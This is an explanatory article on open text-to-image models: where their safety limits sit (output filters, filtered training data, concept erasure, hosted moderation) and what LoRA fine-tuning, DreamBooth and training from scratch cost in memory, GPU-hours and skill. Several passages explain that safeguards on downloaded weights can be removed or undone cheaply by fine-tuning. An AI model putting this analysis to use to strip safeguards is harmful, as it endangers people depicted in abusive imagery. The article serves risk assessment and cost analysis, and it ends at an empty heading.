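# The cost of removing safety limits from open image models by fine-tuning or retraining

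## Open image models and where their safety limits sit

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Most open ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the description, until an image is left. Some companies keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the millions or billions of numbers set during training) so anyone can download the model, run it at home and alter it.

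Both kinds of developer add safety limits, meaning anything intended to stop a model from producing certain images. The most serious cases are child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which shows real people in intimate or sexual scenes without their consent. A company can keep a limit in place on its own server, but people who download a model can remove the limits on their copy. The computing, money, data and skill this takes range from none to as much as building a new model would require, depending mostly on where the limit sits.

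### From caption to picture

A diffusion model has three parts. The text encoder converts the prompt, say "a lighthouse at dusk", into a list of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word. The denoising network takes these vectors and a grid of numbers, which starts as pure noise, and estimates the noise in the grid. The program subtracts a portion of that estimate and feeds the result back into the network for another round. After the last round, the image decoder converts the grid into pixels. The sample code on the download page for *FLUX.2-dev*, a large open model from Black Forest Labs, runs 50 rounds, with a comment that 28 can be a good compromise.

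The words influence the picture through cross-attention, which *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) describes while locating where safety methods act. At each layer, the network compares every position in the grid with every text vector and mixes in information from the closest matches. This lets "lighthouse" shape one part of the scene while "dusk" colours all of it.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the bits in a digital image record detail too fine for anyone to notice, and that a network working on raw pixels has to process all of it. They trained a separate compressor, then ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, called the latent. If the compressor shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, with one sixty-fourth as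 many positions to process. Stable Diffusion, the 2022 release that made open image models popular, used this design and ran on ordinary graphics cards.

To train the denoising network, developers take a captioned image, add a known amount of noise, and adjust the weights so that the network predicts that noise better. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, define the quantity that training makes as small as possible, which amounts to this:

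$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat{\epsilon}_\theta(x_t,t,p)\rVert^2\,\big],\qquad\text{where}\quad x_t=\alpha_t x+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a training image (in a latent model, its compressed form), $p$ is its caption, and $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same size as $x$, drawn from a normal distribution. The step number $t$, drawn at random between 1 and a maximum $T$, sets how noisy the example is: $\alpha_t$ scales the image, $\sigma_t$ scales the noise, and the scaled image and noise add up to $x_t$, the noisy picture that goes into the network. The network's weights are $\theta$, and its prediction of the noise is $\hat{\epsilon}_\theta$. The double bars with the small 2 measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual noise, $w_t$ balances the easy noise levels against the hard ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions,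 noise and steps.

The caption is most useful at the noisiest steps, when the lighthouse is almost invisible and the words are the best available evidence of what is under the noise. Training strengthens whatever connections between words and shapes improve the prediction.

The formula treats permitted and forbidden subjects the same way. Training links words to shapes using whatever pairs the developer supplies, so the model learns little about what a subject's name looks like if the subject is missing from those pairs. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples, minimises the same quantity over the new pairs. One family of safety methods uses this quantity with the sign reversed. Li and colleagues reduce a model's ability to draw unwanted material by making its noise predictions worse on examples of that material, while a second term keeps its other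 predictions close to the original model's. A safety limit inside the weights is therefore a set of adjustments to $\theta$, which later training can change.

Newer models are designed differently, but this point still applies. FLUX.2 replaces the small text encoder of earlier models with a vision-language model of 24 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature*. Ideogram 4, an open model released in 2026, predicts a "velocity" instead of the noise, according to Hugging Face's documentation, *Ideogram 4*. The velocity is the direction in which the noisy grid should move to become an image. A few open models are not diffusion models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image, whose release the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *英伟达开放 Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B 生图 AI 模型权重* in November 2026, is autoregressive, which means it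 builds a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. The experiments on whether safety limits last mostly test diffusion models, and their results may not apply to other kinds of model.

### Hosted models and open ones

When a model stays on a company's servers, every request passes through software that the company controls. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how a language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it before image generation starts. A second model, trained to reason about content rules, then examines the text and any uploaded images, and later the finished image before the user sees it.

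OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. Across all categories, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, 21.9% triggered a block, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. For sexual content, the shares were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%. Nearly all the measured protection in this category therefore came from software around the model, which is not included in downloaded weights. What the bare model would have drawn can't be determined from these figures, because some of the blocks came before it had drawn anything.

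*Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), by the developer Black Forest Labs, describes how open release limits the company's control over its model. Anyone can modify the model or deploy it without the company's oversight, sometimes on consumer hardware. If someone discovers a weakness after release, the company cannot withdraw the copies already in circulation, and better safeguards in the next version do not fix them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found little work on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models and listed sixteen unsolved technical problems.

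Low quality limits the misuse of open image models less than it did in 2022. The best hosted models are still better, but someone who switches to an open model no longer loses very much quality. The image-generating part of Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 has only 7 billion parameters, and the model runs on a graphics card several years old. On Alibaba's own benchmark it scored 60.2, against 59.82 for Google's hosted Nano Banana 2.0 and 67 for OpenAI's best image model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*. Qwen did less well on the AI Arena leaderboard, with 1,228 points to OpenAI's 1,423.

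### Where a limit can sit

Filter software is the simplest kind of limit. One program checks the prompt, another checks the finished picture, and either can stop the process. According to the technology site i-SCOOP, Ideogram 4 comes with code that sends prompts and outputs to an outside moderation company, and Ideogram requires anyone who redistributes the model to keep filters at least as strong. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies the basic weakness of filtering as leaving the knowledge inside the diffusion model unchanged. Li and colleagues note that users can easily remove such filters once a model is open. Methods that steer image generation without changing the weights also depend on whoever runs the model to leave them on.

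Developers can also limit a model by filtering its training data, which means running detectors over the image collection and discarding certain material before training starts. Both Black Forest Labs and Ideogram do this. *AEGIS* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that some unsafe material slips past the detectors. A developer who discovers this after training would have to clean the data and retrain the whole model, at a cost that *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure* calls prohibitive.

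That expense is one reason why developers also change the weights of finished models. This is usually called concept erasure, and it aims to make a model unable to produce a chosen subject without affecting its other abilities. Alam and colleagues group the methods by where they intervene. Some alter the text vectors before they reach the denoising network, some weaken the attention between words and picture, and some change the network's weights more generally. Black Forest Labs applied several rounds of safety training to FLUX.2 before release. Unlike a filter, a change to the weights is part of the file that people download, and it still applies when someone runs the model without any other software.

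Hosted services have another kind of limit, which includes terms of use, monitoring, the power to suspend accounts, and a language model that reads each prompt first. OpenAI's 2023 *DALL E 3 System Card* describes an early form of this, in which ChatGPT wrote the prompts for the image model and declined to write some of them, backed by prompt classifiers and lists of blocked terms. An open model has only a licence in place of all this. The FLUX.2 [dev] licence requires users to run filters or review outputs by hand, and Black Forest Labs reserves the right to contact known deployers at random to verify that they do. A business that advertises the model can expect to be contacted, but the company would not know about someone running it privately at home.

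### What "refusal" means for a picture

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests in words as a safety limit. Most open image models cannot do this, because their only output is a picture.

*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes system-level refusal, where the surrounding software returns an error or no output, from model-level refusal, where the model declines in writing. The commercial systems tested did refuse, but none of the open-source models refused in either way, although models of this type can write text and so could in principle decline in writing.

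When an open diffusion model reaches a safety limit, it usually produces an odd picture. The people who labelled test images for Black Forest Labs recorded what they called the model's defensive response, such as ignoring the prompt, cropping the image or obscuring part of it. Even an outright block can be hard to recognise. According to mflux-community, which distributes a compressed copy of Ideogram 4, a blocked request returns a flat grey image with no error message.

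Researchers therefore have to measure safety by judging the pictures rather than just counting refusals, and they usually use automatic classifiers to do it. Alam and colleagues compared their classifiers with the majority vote of three people on 250 images. The classifiers wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe images and missed about 11% of the unsafe ones. With error rates like these, a small difference between two models' safety scores is weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

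The cost of removing a safety limit also depends on why the model fails to draw a subject. The model may never have had the material to draw it, or later training may have steered the model away from it, and these cases can look the same from the outside. Missing material has to be supplied through new images, but if training suppressed the subject, disturbing that suppression may be enough, since much of the original knowledge can still be in the weights. Alam and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless pictures for an unrelated purpose can do this by accident.

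### Three levels of effort

The cost of removing a limit therefore depends on its kind, and "removing the safety limits" of an open model has no single price.

| Kind of limit | On a downloaded copy | What stands in the way of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Checks and rules of a hosted service | Absent | Nothing technical; a licence may still bind the user |
| Filter software | Works while the operator keeps it | The licence and the operator's own choice |
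| Filtered training data | Built into the weights | Need for new images and further training |
| Changes to finished weights | Built into the weights | Need for further training, perhaps only a little |

For the last two rows, someone has to do some training, though not necessarily the person who wants the result. The easiest option is to download a model that someone else has already altered. Such derivative models are a normal part of open release, and people make them for many purposes, such as producing images in a watercolour style or a company's product photographs. The page for FLUX.2 [dev] listed 65 adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour), 26 fine-tuned versions and about 320,000 downloads of the original in a month. The person downloading an altered model needs storage, a suitable graphics card and the time to find the file.

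Fine-tuning a model oneself takes more: a set of captioned example images, a graphics card with enough memory for training, some hours of its time, and enough skill to notice when the result has gone wrong. LoRA, a technique that trains a small added set of numbers and leaves the original weights frozen, has considerably reduced the computing required. The developer has already paid to train a model that can draw light, perspective, fabric and faces, so fine-tuning only has to supply or restore what is missing.

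Training from scratch means paying for all of that again, and it requires a collection of captioned images large enough to teach a network what things look like. It is the only one of the three routes that starts without another developer's limits, and its cost would become the relevant one if fine-tuning could no longer get around those limits.

Developers have often released open image models without testing how much harder their safeguards make it to remove safety limits by fine-tuning. Black Forest Labs commissioned an evaluation that ran close to 4,000 prompts across its own and rival models, but it did not directly measure resistance to fine-tuning. The company expects its safeguards to increase the expertise, data and computing that an attacker needs, but has published no figure for how much.

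## What fine-tuning changes and what it requires

Suppose a potter wants an open model to draw bowls and vases in her own glazes, so that she can plan a catalogue before firing anything. The model can already draw bowls, shelves and window light, but it hasn't been trained on images of her speckled blue-green glaze. To fine-tune it, she photographs twenty pots, writes a short caption for each, and runs a training program for about an hour.

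The program trains the network to predict noise, as the developer did, but on her photographs. At each step, it calculates a gradient for every weight it may change. The gradient shows whether a higher or lower value would have improved the prediction, and by how much. The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that improves the prediction and goes on to another photograph. After several hundred steps, prompts that resemble her captions produce images of pots that resemble hers.

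Fine-tuning techniques differ mostly in how many weights they update. That number largely determines how much memory the job needs, and so whether it can run on a home computer.

### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a complete new model as large as the original. In *FLUX.2 Klein Training*, a guide to adapting the smaller FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs suggests full fine-tuning for specialised domains. It recommends high-end hardware and says training takes days to weeks. For most other purposes, such as teaching a style or a recurring character, the company suggests LoRA, which takes one to three hours on a consumer graphics card.

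### LoRA

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation for language models because retraining all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 for each new task was too expensive. People working with image models later adopted the method.

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA replaces a matrix $W_0$ with

$$W = W_0 + BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}$$

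where $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns and stays frozen. The matrix $B$ is tall and thin, with $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, while $A$ is short and wide, with $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Their product has the same shape as $W_0$, so the two can be added together. The user chooses $r$, known as the rank, and keeps it small.

The number of trained values per matrix is $r(d+k)$, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, against $dk$ for full fine-tuning. For a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 at rank 16:

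$$16\times(3{,}072+3{,}072)=98{,}304\qquad\text{against}\qquad 3{,}072\times3{,}072=9{,}437{,}184$$

LoRA therefore trains about 1% as many numbers, but this restricts what the correction can do. In effect, $A$ measures 16 features of the layer's input, and $B$ determines how each one changes the output. A glaze probably fits within that limit, since it is a fairly consistent combination of colour, shine and texture.

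Many users train an even smaller share. In Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* (2025), engineers taught a model of 11.9 billion parameters the style of the art nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. They used rank 4 and applied corrections only to the attention layers, so they trained just 4,669,440 numbers, equal to 0.04% of the model's parameters. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up about 9 megabytes, compared with 24 gigabytes for the model.

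Such a small file is easy to store and share. A user can load it alongside the original model, combine it with other LoRA files, or add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently and save the result as a new model. A developer's safety edits remain in $W_0$, but the network computes with $W_0 + BA$.

Whether LoRA lowers quality is less clear for images than for text. In the *LoRA* paper, the method matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on four language models. Black Forest Labs says full fine-tuning gives the most flexibility and the best quality, but its guide includes no measurements to support this.

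### DreamBooth

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) teaches a model one particular subject, such as a single dog or vase, from only three to five casual photographs. Every photograph has the same caption, made up of a rare identifier and an ordinary noun for the type of object. For a potter's favourite vase, each caption would read "a [V] vase", with the identifier in place of [V].

The noun connects the new subject to what the model has already learned. The model was trained on images of thousands of vases, from all sides and in all kinds of light, so it only has to learn how this one differs. The identifier should have as little existing meaning as possible. Ordinary English words worked poorly because training first had to detach them from their usual meanings. Random strings of letters often did no better, since the software can split them into single letters that the model already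 associates with other things.

Repeating the noun in every caption causes a problem that Ruiz and colleagues call language drift, in which the word "vase" gradually comes to mean the potter's vase and the model forgets how to draw others. Their remedy uses pictures from the model itself. Before training, the program generates a collection of ordinary vases, and then it trains on both sets together:

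$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{her vase}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary vases}}$$

Both terms measure the usual prediction error. The second term grows if the model gets worse at drawing the vases it could draw before, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Ruiz and colleagues tested DreamBooth on 30 subjects, including backpacks, toys, sunglasses and pets. They compared it with textual inversion, which freezes the whole network and learns only a new word vector. When asked which method's pictures looked more like the subject, people chose DreamBooth 68% of the time and textual inversion 22%, with the rest undecided. On an automatic measure of likeness, DreamBooth scored 0.668 and textual inversion 0.569, while different real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774. Changing the network therefore reproduced subjects better than learning a word vector alone, though still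 imperfectly.

Training all layers of the network gave the closest likeness, and a run on Stable Diffusion took about five minutes on an A100, a data-centre card. Full fine-tuning was quick here because the model was small by today's standards and had only one object to learn. On larger models, people now often combine the two techniques by using DreamBooth's captions to train a LoRA.

### Memory

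A training program has to store several numbers for each weight it changes. In a common arrangement, the weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. A more precise copy of the weight takes 4, because tiny adjustments would otherwise disappear in rounding. The optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight, keeps two running averages of past gradients at 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes, so for a model of 12 billion parameters:

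$$12\times10^{9}\times16\ \text{bytes}=192\ \text{GB}$$

This leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps in memory while it computes the gradients. Hugging Face gives a lower estimate of about 120 GB for full fine-tuning of FLUX.1-dev, probably because it assumes 16-bit numbers throughout. That would take 8 bytes per parameter, or about 95 GB, plus activations and the model's other parts. Both estimates are far more than the memory on a consumer card.

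With LoRA, the 12 billion frozen weights need no gradients, averages or precise copies, but they still have to be in memory for the network to run, which takes 24 GB at 16 bits. In *LoRA*, the technique cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 but the memory by only a factor of 3, because the frozen weights account for most of the memory that remains.

Quantisation reduces that remainder. At 4 bits per weight, 12 billion weights fit into 6 GB, but each weight can take only 16 values. Rounding this coarse would ruin ordinary training, since most adjustments would be too small to move a weight from one value to the next. It works with LoRA because the adjustments go into $A$ and $B$, which stay at full precision.

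When Hugging Face trained a LoRA on FLUX.1-dev, it used 26 GB of memory with the frozen weights at 16 bits, slightly more than the 24 GB on an RTX 4090, a consumer card. With the weights at 4 bits, it used about 9 GB. The program also saved memory by converting all captions to vectors and compressing all pictures beforehand, so the text encoder and the compressor did not have to stay in the card's memory. It discarded many activations and recalculated them when needed, which saves memory but takes longer. It also used an optimiser that stores its averages at 8 bits. This would save some 72 GB in full fine-tuning of this model but saved only about 28 MB here, because LoRA trains so few numbers.

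The table compares this arithmetic with published requirements for models of different sizes. The figures for Alibaba's 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image come from *Qwen Image Quickstart*, part of a training program's documentation. The figures for the full-sized FLUX.2 [dev] come from RunComfy, a company that rents out machines for training.

| Model (parameters) | Full training at 16 bytes each | Frozen weights at 16 bits | Frozen weights at 4 bits | Published VRAM for LoRA training |
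|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein] (4 billion) | 64 GB | 8 GB | 2 GB | 12 GB minimum |
| FLUX.2 [klein] (9 billion) | 144 GB | 18 GB | 4.5 GB | 22 GB minimum |
| FLUX.1-dev (12 billion) | 192 GB | 24 GB | 6 GB | About 9 GB measured at 4 bits |
| Qwen-Image (20 billion) | 320 GB | 40 GB | 10 GB | 24 GB minimum, 40 GB or more recommended |
| FLUX.2 [dev] (32 billion) | 512 GB | 64 GB | 16 GB | 24 GB minimum, 48 GB or more recommended |

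The figures in the last column do not rise steadily with model size because they are not directly comparable. Hugging Face measured one run set up to save memory, using fairly small images, while the other entries are recommendations that allow some spare memory. Every model in the table can be fine-tuned on a 24 GB card using a published method.

That route leaves little spare memory for the two largest models. *Qwen Image Quickstart* warns that a 24 GB card can run out of memory just producing test pictures during training. RunComfy cites users who needed 27 to 28.5 GB for a related 20-billion-parameter editing model at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and 25 to 26 GB at 768 by 768. Fitting such a model onto a smaller card requires heavier quantisation or moving parts of the model between the card and the computer's main memory, which is slow.

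Few memory measurements are available for FLUX.2 [dev]. Hugging Face's *Welcome FLUX.2* (2025) reports that generating an image takes more than 80 GB if the whole model stays on the GPU, and that LoRA training is even harder on consumer hardware. The article describes training the model on a tarot deck from 1920 but doesn't include the memory used. One version of Hugging Face's instructions for the training script has the placeholder "XXGB" instead of a memory figure.

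Newer models need less memory to fine-tune because they are smaller. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 has 7 billion parameters, down from 20 billion in its predecessor, according to The Decoder. At 16 bits, this reduces the frozen weights from 40 GB to 14 GB. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) introduced an open model with 5.6 billion parameters that outranked the company's 9-billion-parameter model in internal tests. Its weights take 11.2 GB at 16 bits and 5.6 GB at 8 bits. Black Forest Labs says the smaller size makes the model cheaper to adapt, and it released a base version specifically for fine-tuning.

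### The cost of a run, and of the runs that fail

The money spent on a fine-tune is roughly

$$\text{cost}=D+n\times g\times h\times p$$

where $D$ is the cost of collecting and captioning the images, $n$ is the number of runs including failures, $g$ is the number of GPUs, $h$ is the hours per run, and $p$ is the price of one GPU for an hour. The product $g\times h$ gives the GPU-hours in a run.

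Fine-tuning a small model costs very little in computing. Batifol (2026), in *Fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] with a LoRA under 60 minutes* puts a run on the 4-billion-parameter version at about an hour and roughly $0.50 on a rented RTX 4090. *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*, a starter guide to the same model, gives 30 to 40 minutes for the same cost. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, quotes 15 to 45 minutes on a single GPU for its packaged version of fine-tuning. These figures come from people with an interest in making training look easy (Batifol works for Black Forest Labs), and they describe runs that succeed. Still, they are close enough to establish the scale as about one GPU-hour.

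Training time depends on the graphics card. Hugging Face's Mucha run took 41 minutes on an RTX 4090, and the engineers expected it to take about four hours on a T4, an older card that Google offers free through Colab. The T4 run would use about six times as many GPU-hours but might cost nothing, although a run that long could hit Colab's usage limits.

Full fine-tuning costs much more than training a LoRA. At 16 bytes of memory per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model needs at least two 80 GB data-centre cards. If training lasts a week, near the lower end of Black Forest Labs' range, it uses 336 GPU-hours, at a higher hourly price than LoRA training. Black Forest Labs estimates that a LoRA takes one to three GPU-hours.

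People rarely get the result they want on the first attempt, so $n$ matters. If the potter needs ten tries at $0.50, she spends $5 on computing, and she can use the same photographs each time. Finding good settings for an unfamiliar model costs much more. The tutorial *Qwen Image Models Training* claims to draw on 21 days of experiments and more than $800 in cloud fees, enough to pay for 1,600 of Batifol's runs. Nobody has checked that figure, and the tutorial promotes a product. Still, it is plausible that one person pays to find good settings and publishes them, and that everyone who copies them needs far fewer attempts.

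The remaining term, $D$, is mostly someone's time for a small fine-tune. Batifol advises using 15 to 40 images that share a look but vary in subject and angle, each at least 1,024 pixels on its longer side. The potter could photograph her pots in an afternoon. For someone whose subject is rare or hard to photograph, collecting the images would be the most expensive part of the job, and cheaper GPUs would not reduce that expense.

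### Skill, and the tools that replace it

In 2022, someone who wanted to try DreamBooth had to do much of the work that software now handles. Google developed the method and used it mainly on Imagen, a model the public could not download. Within months, outside programmers had adapted it to Stable Diffusion and released their code. Users then needed to buy or rent a graphics card with more memory than most hobbyists had. They also had to install compatible software libraries, run programs from a command line, choose the training settings, and recognise from the pictures when a setting was wrong.

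Ready-made scripts let people fine-tune a model without writing the training code. *From Pampas to Pixels* (2024) describes how researchers used code from Hugging Face's library to train image models on the Gaúcho culture of southern Brazil, which general models often represent only superficially. The paper still describes fine-tuning as costly and dependent on powerful GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with the fifty-cent runs of two years later.

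Using a fine-tuning script still takes some technical skill. Hugging Face's instructions for FLUX.2 [dev] require the user to accept the model's licence on a web page, log in, install the library from source in a clean environment, add further packages, and launch training with a command that has about twenty options. The instructions describe fine-tuning this model as experimental and encourage people to try different settings. An experienced programmer would manage in an afternoon, but someone with no programming background might well give up during installation.

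Graphical programs remove most of these obstacles. With the route Batifol recommends, the user starts a rented machine with one click, opens a training program in the web browser, uploads a folder of pictures, picks the model from a list and presses a button. The starter guide provides a complete settings file in which only three lines need changing. Software can also write the captions, although the guide estimates that about a quarter will need correcting. Using the finished LoRA doesn't require a graphics card at home either, since Black Forest Labs lets customers upload LoRAs and generate pictures on its servers.

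The tools still break. According to *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B*, the training program crashes unless the user adds a line missing from the developer's official example. A beginner would struggle to diagnose that alone, but only one person has to find the problem and publish the fix.

Judging the pictures is harder to automate. The potter has to notice if every photograph shows the same wooden shelf, because the model will otherwise learn the shelf along with the glaze. She also has to decide what to put in the captions. If she describes the glaze in each caption, the model ties its appearance to those words and may not produce it without them. If she describes only the object and its surroundings, the model associates the new identifier with whatever the photographs share and the captions leave out. Written guides explain all this in a page or two, so it takes only hours to learn.

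Some jobs no longer need training. NVIDIA says FLUX.2 accepts up to six reference pictures with a prompt and keeps a style or subject consistent with them. The company presents this as a replacement for extensive fine-tuning. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts ten. If the potter needs only a few catalogue pictures, she could supply photographs of her glazes with each request instead of fine-tuning the model.

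### What small fine-tunes do badly

A model trained on only twenty photographs can start to memorise them, which is called overfitting. The usual measure of training progress, the prediction error on those photographs, does not reveal the problem. It keeps falling as the model gets better at reproducing them, even while new pictures get worse. According to the starter guide, most styles look best roughly 40% to 80% of the way through its suggested run. The program therefore saves a copy of the model at intervals, together with sample images, and the user picks the best copy by eye.

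Ruiz and colleagues also found that their models tended to repeat the poses and viewpoints in the training photographs, especially after long training. If the potter shot every bowl from slightly above, she may have trouble generating one seen from the side. The second set of pictures reduced both this problem and language drift, and allowed longer training without overfitting, but it required generating about a thousand extra images first.

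The effect on a model's general quality is harder to judge, because practical guides seldom measure it. Hugging Face's engineers concluded that their 4-bit training kept excellent fidelity, but they show only pictures from three prompts, all in the Mucha style, which is little evidence of how the altered model draws anything else. The guides to FLUX.2 [klein] disagree about what happens when a user trains a LoRA on the base model and then runs it on the faster, distilled version, which needs 4 rounds of noise removal instead of 50. The starter guide warns of mild drift, while Batifol reports usually better results.

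Small fine-tunes also depend heavily on what the model learned in its original training. When Ruiz and colleagues used the wrong noun for a subject, or no noun, training took longer and the results were worse. The potter's glazes are cheap to teach because the model can already generate images of pottery. If its developer had removed every picture of pottery from the original training data, her twenty photographs would also have to teach the model what a pot looks like, and the fifty-cent estimate would no longer be reliable.

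## What it costs to train an image model from scratch

The potter could in principle train a new model on pictures she chose herself, instead of fine-tuning one that had never been trained on pottery. In 2022 the computing for such a project cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. By late 2026 a university group had trained a small general-purpose model for $53.

Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and some from better methods, so it helps to compare GPU-hours before dollars. But GPU-hours on different cards aren't equivalent, because newer cards do more training per hour. *Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that its model trained about 2.5 times faster on H100s than on the A100s that were standard in 2022.

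### From $600,000 to under $50,000

Stability AI trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on 256 A100s. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the total at about 150,000 GPU-hours and $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. That works out at $4 per GPU-hour. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, also cites Mostaque but puts the cost at around $300,000, which would fit the same number of hours at $2 each. Sehwag and colleagues put version 2.1 at about 200,000 A100-hours.

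MosaicML, a company that sold training software and computing, then set out to reproduce Stable Diffusion 2 as cheaply as possible. Its first estimate was $160,000, and within months it had trained a comparable model for $47,700. Patel, Yuen and colleagues calculate in *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)* that the training itself takes 21,000 A100-hours, or just under $42,000. That is a fourteenth of Mostaque's $600,000, because training took a seventh of the GPU-hours and each hour cost half as much.

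MosaicML's savings came from running the same training more efficiently. The program compressed each picture and encoded each caption once, before training began, instead of every time the picture came up. It also used lower numerical precision in some layers to free memory. Together with a bug fix, these changes let each card process 16 pictures at a time instead of 4. The program kept a running average of the weights to make the final model more stable, but computed it only for the last 50,000 of 1.4 million steps. With these and a few other changes, training ran 2.7 times faster than in the company's earlier version. The model still had to process 2.8 billion pictures, counting repeats.

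### Making each picture cheaper

Later teams reduced the amount of work itself. Sehwag and colleagues start from a rule of thumb for the type of network that most new image models use:

$$\text{training cost}\;\propto\;M\times N\times S$$

Here $M$ is the number of pictures processed, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $S$ is the number of patches in each picture. A patch is a small square that the network handles as one unit, much as a language model handles a word. In this model, a 256-by-256-pixel picture has 256 patches and a 512-by-512-pixel picture has 1,024.

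They kept $N$ fairly large, at 1.16 billion, because they expected a smaller network to learn fewer subjects. They cut $S$ instead, by hiding a random 75% of the patches during most of the training. Hiding patches damages the model if nothing else changes, because a patch holds no information about its neighbours and the network never sees most of the picture. They therefore put a small extra network, the patch-mixer, in front of the main one. It reads all the patches and spreads information between them before the program drops three quarters of them. In a small-scale test, hiding patches without the patch-mixer gave a score of 16.5 on a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where lower is better. With the patch-mixer the score was 5.03, close to the 3.79 reached with nothing hidden.

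In the final run's training at the lower resolution, 250,000 steps with hidden patches cost $800, while 30,000 steps on complete pictures cost $271. Hiding patches therefore cut the cost of a step by almost two thirds.

The whole run took 2.6 days on one machine with eight H100s. That is about 500 GPU-hours, which cost $1,890 at $3.75 per hour. On eight A100s, the run would have taken 6.6 days, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have taken 781 days, about 118 times as long.

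The resulting model was roughly as good as the early versions of Stable Diffusion. It scored 0.46 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.43 and version 2.1 scored 0.50. The model did slightly worse than both on FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. It failed to write even simple words, and it put objects in the requested position only 9% of the time.

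### Learning more from fewer pictures

*PRX Part 3* (2026) describes a 24-hour training run in which Photoroom, a photo-editing company, combined several newer techniques to train its PRX model on 32 H200 GPUs. The run took 768 GPU-hours, or about $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model processed about 113 million images, counting repeats, roughly one twenty-fifth as many as MosaicML's.

This version of PRX works directly on pixels, without the separate compressor that most image models use. It reads them in patches of 32 by 32, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,024 patches, the same number that Sehwag and colleagues' model used at half the width and height. Training on such large patches is difficult if the network has to predict noise, which can take any form, so PRX predicts the clean picture instead. Clean pictures are easier to predict because real pictures make up a tiny, orderly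 fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels.

PRX also reduces computation on patches, but by routing them instead of hiding them. Half the patches skip most of the network's middle layers and rejoin the others near the end. Photoroom's *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which tests this and other techniques separately, reports that routing made training 23% faster at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and improved FID from 17.4 to 14.1 (lower is better). At 256 by 256, training was only 4% faster and quality got worse, because small images have too few patches for routing to help much.

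Other techniques help the model learn more from each step. An untrained image model has to learn what objects look like while also learning to remove noise. Models built to analyse pictures, such as Meta's DINOv3, already have a good internal description of objects. The training program gives DINOv3 a clean picture and the image model a noisy version of it, then adjusts the image model so that its internal description of each patch moves closer to DINOv3's. In Photoroom's tests, this alignment improved FID from 18.2 to 14.6 over the same number of steps, although each step took about 14% longer. Photoroom recommends turning the alignment off later in training because it eventually limits fine detail.

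Replacing the usual optimiser with a newer one called Muon also improved FID, from 18.2 to 15.6. These gains can't simply be added up, because each figure comes from a single run that changed one thing, but the one-day run used all of the techniques.

Data had some of the largest effects. When Photoroom replaced long, detailed captions with single short sentences, FID doubled to 36.8. Detailed captions give the network more information about the light, the materials and the arrangement of objects in a picture. Adding synthetic pictures, made by other image models, also seems to help when the budget is small. Sehwag and colleagues trained one model on real pictures only and another on a mixture of real and synthetic ones. GPT-4o, used in place of human judges, chose the mixture-trained model's output in 63% of comparisons on one set of prompts and the other model's in 21%. Both models had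 the same GenEval score, so the benefit was mostly in details that this benchmark does not measure.

Photoroom compared training on a million synthetic pictures with training on a million photographs. The model learned clean composition faster from the synthetic pictures, but its output looked smoother and more artificial.

### The same hourly rate for both runs

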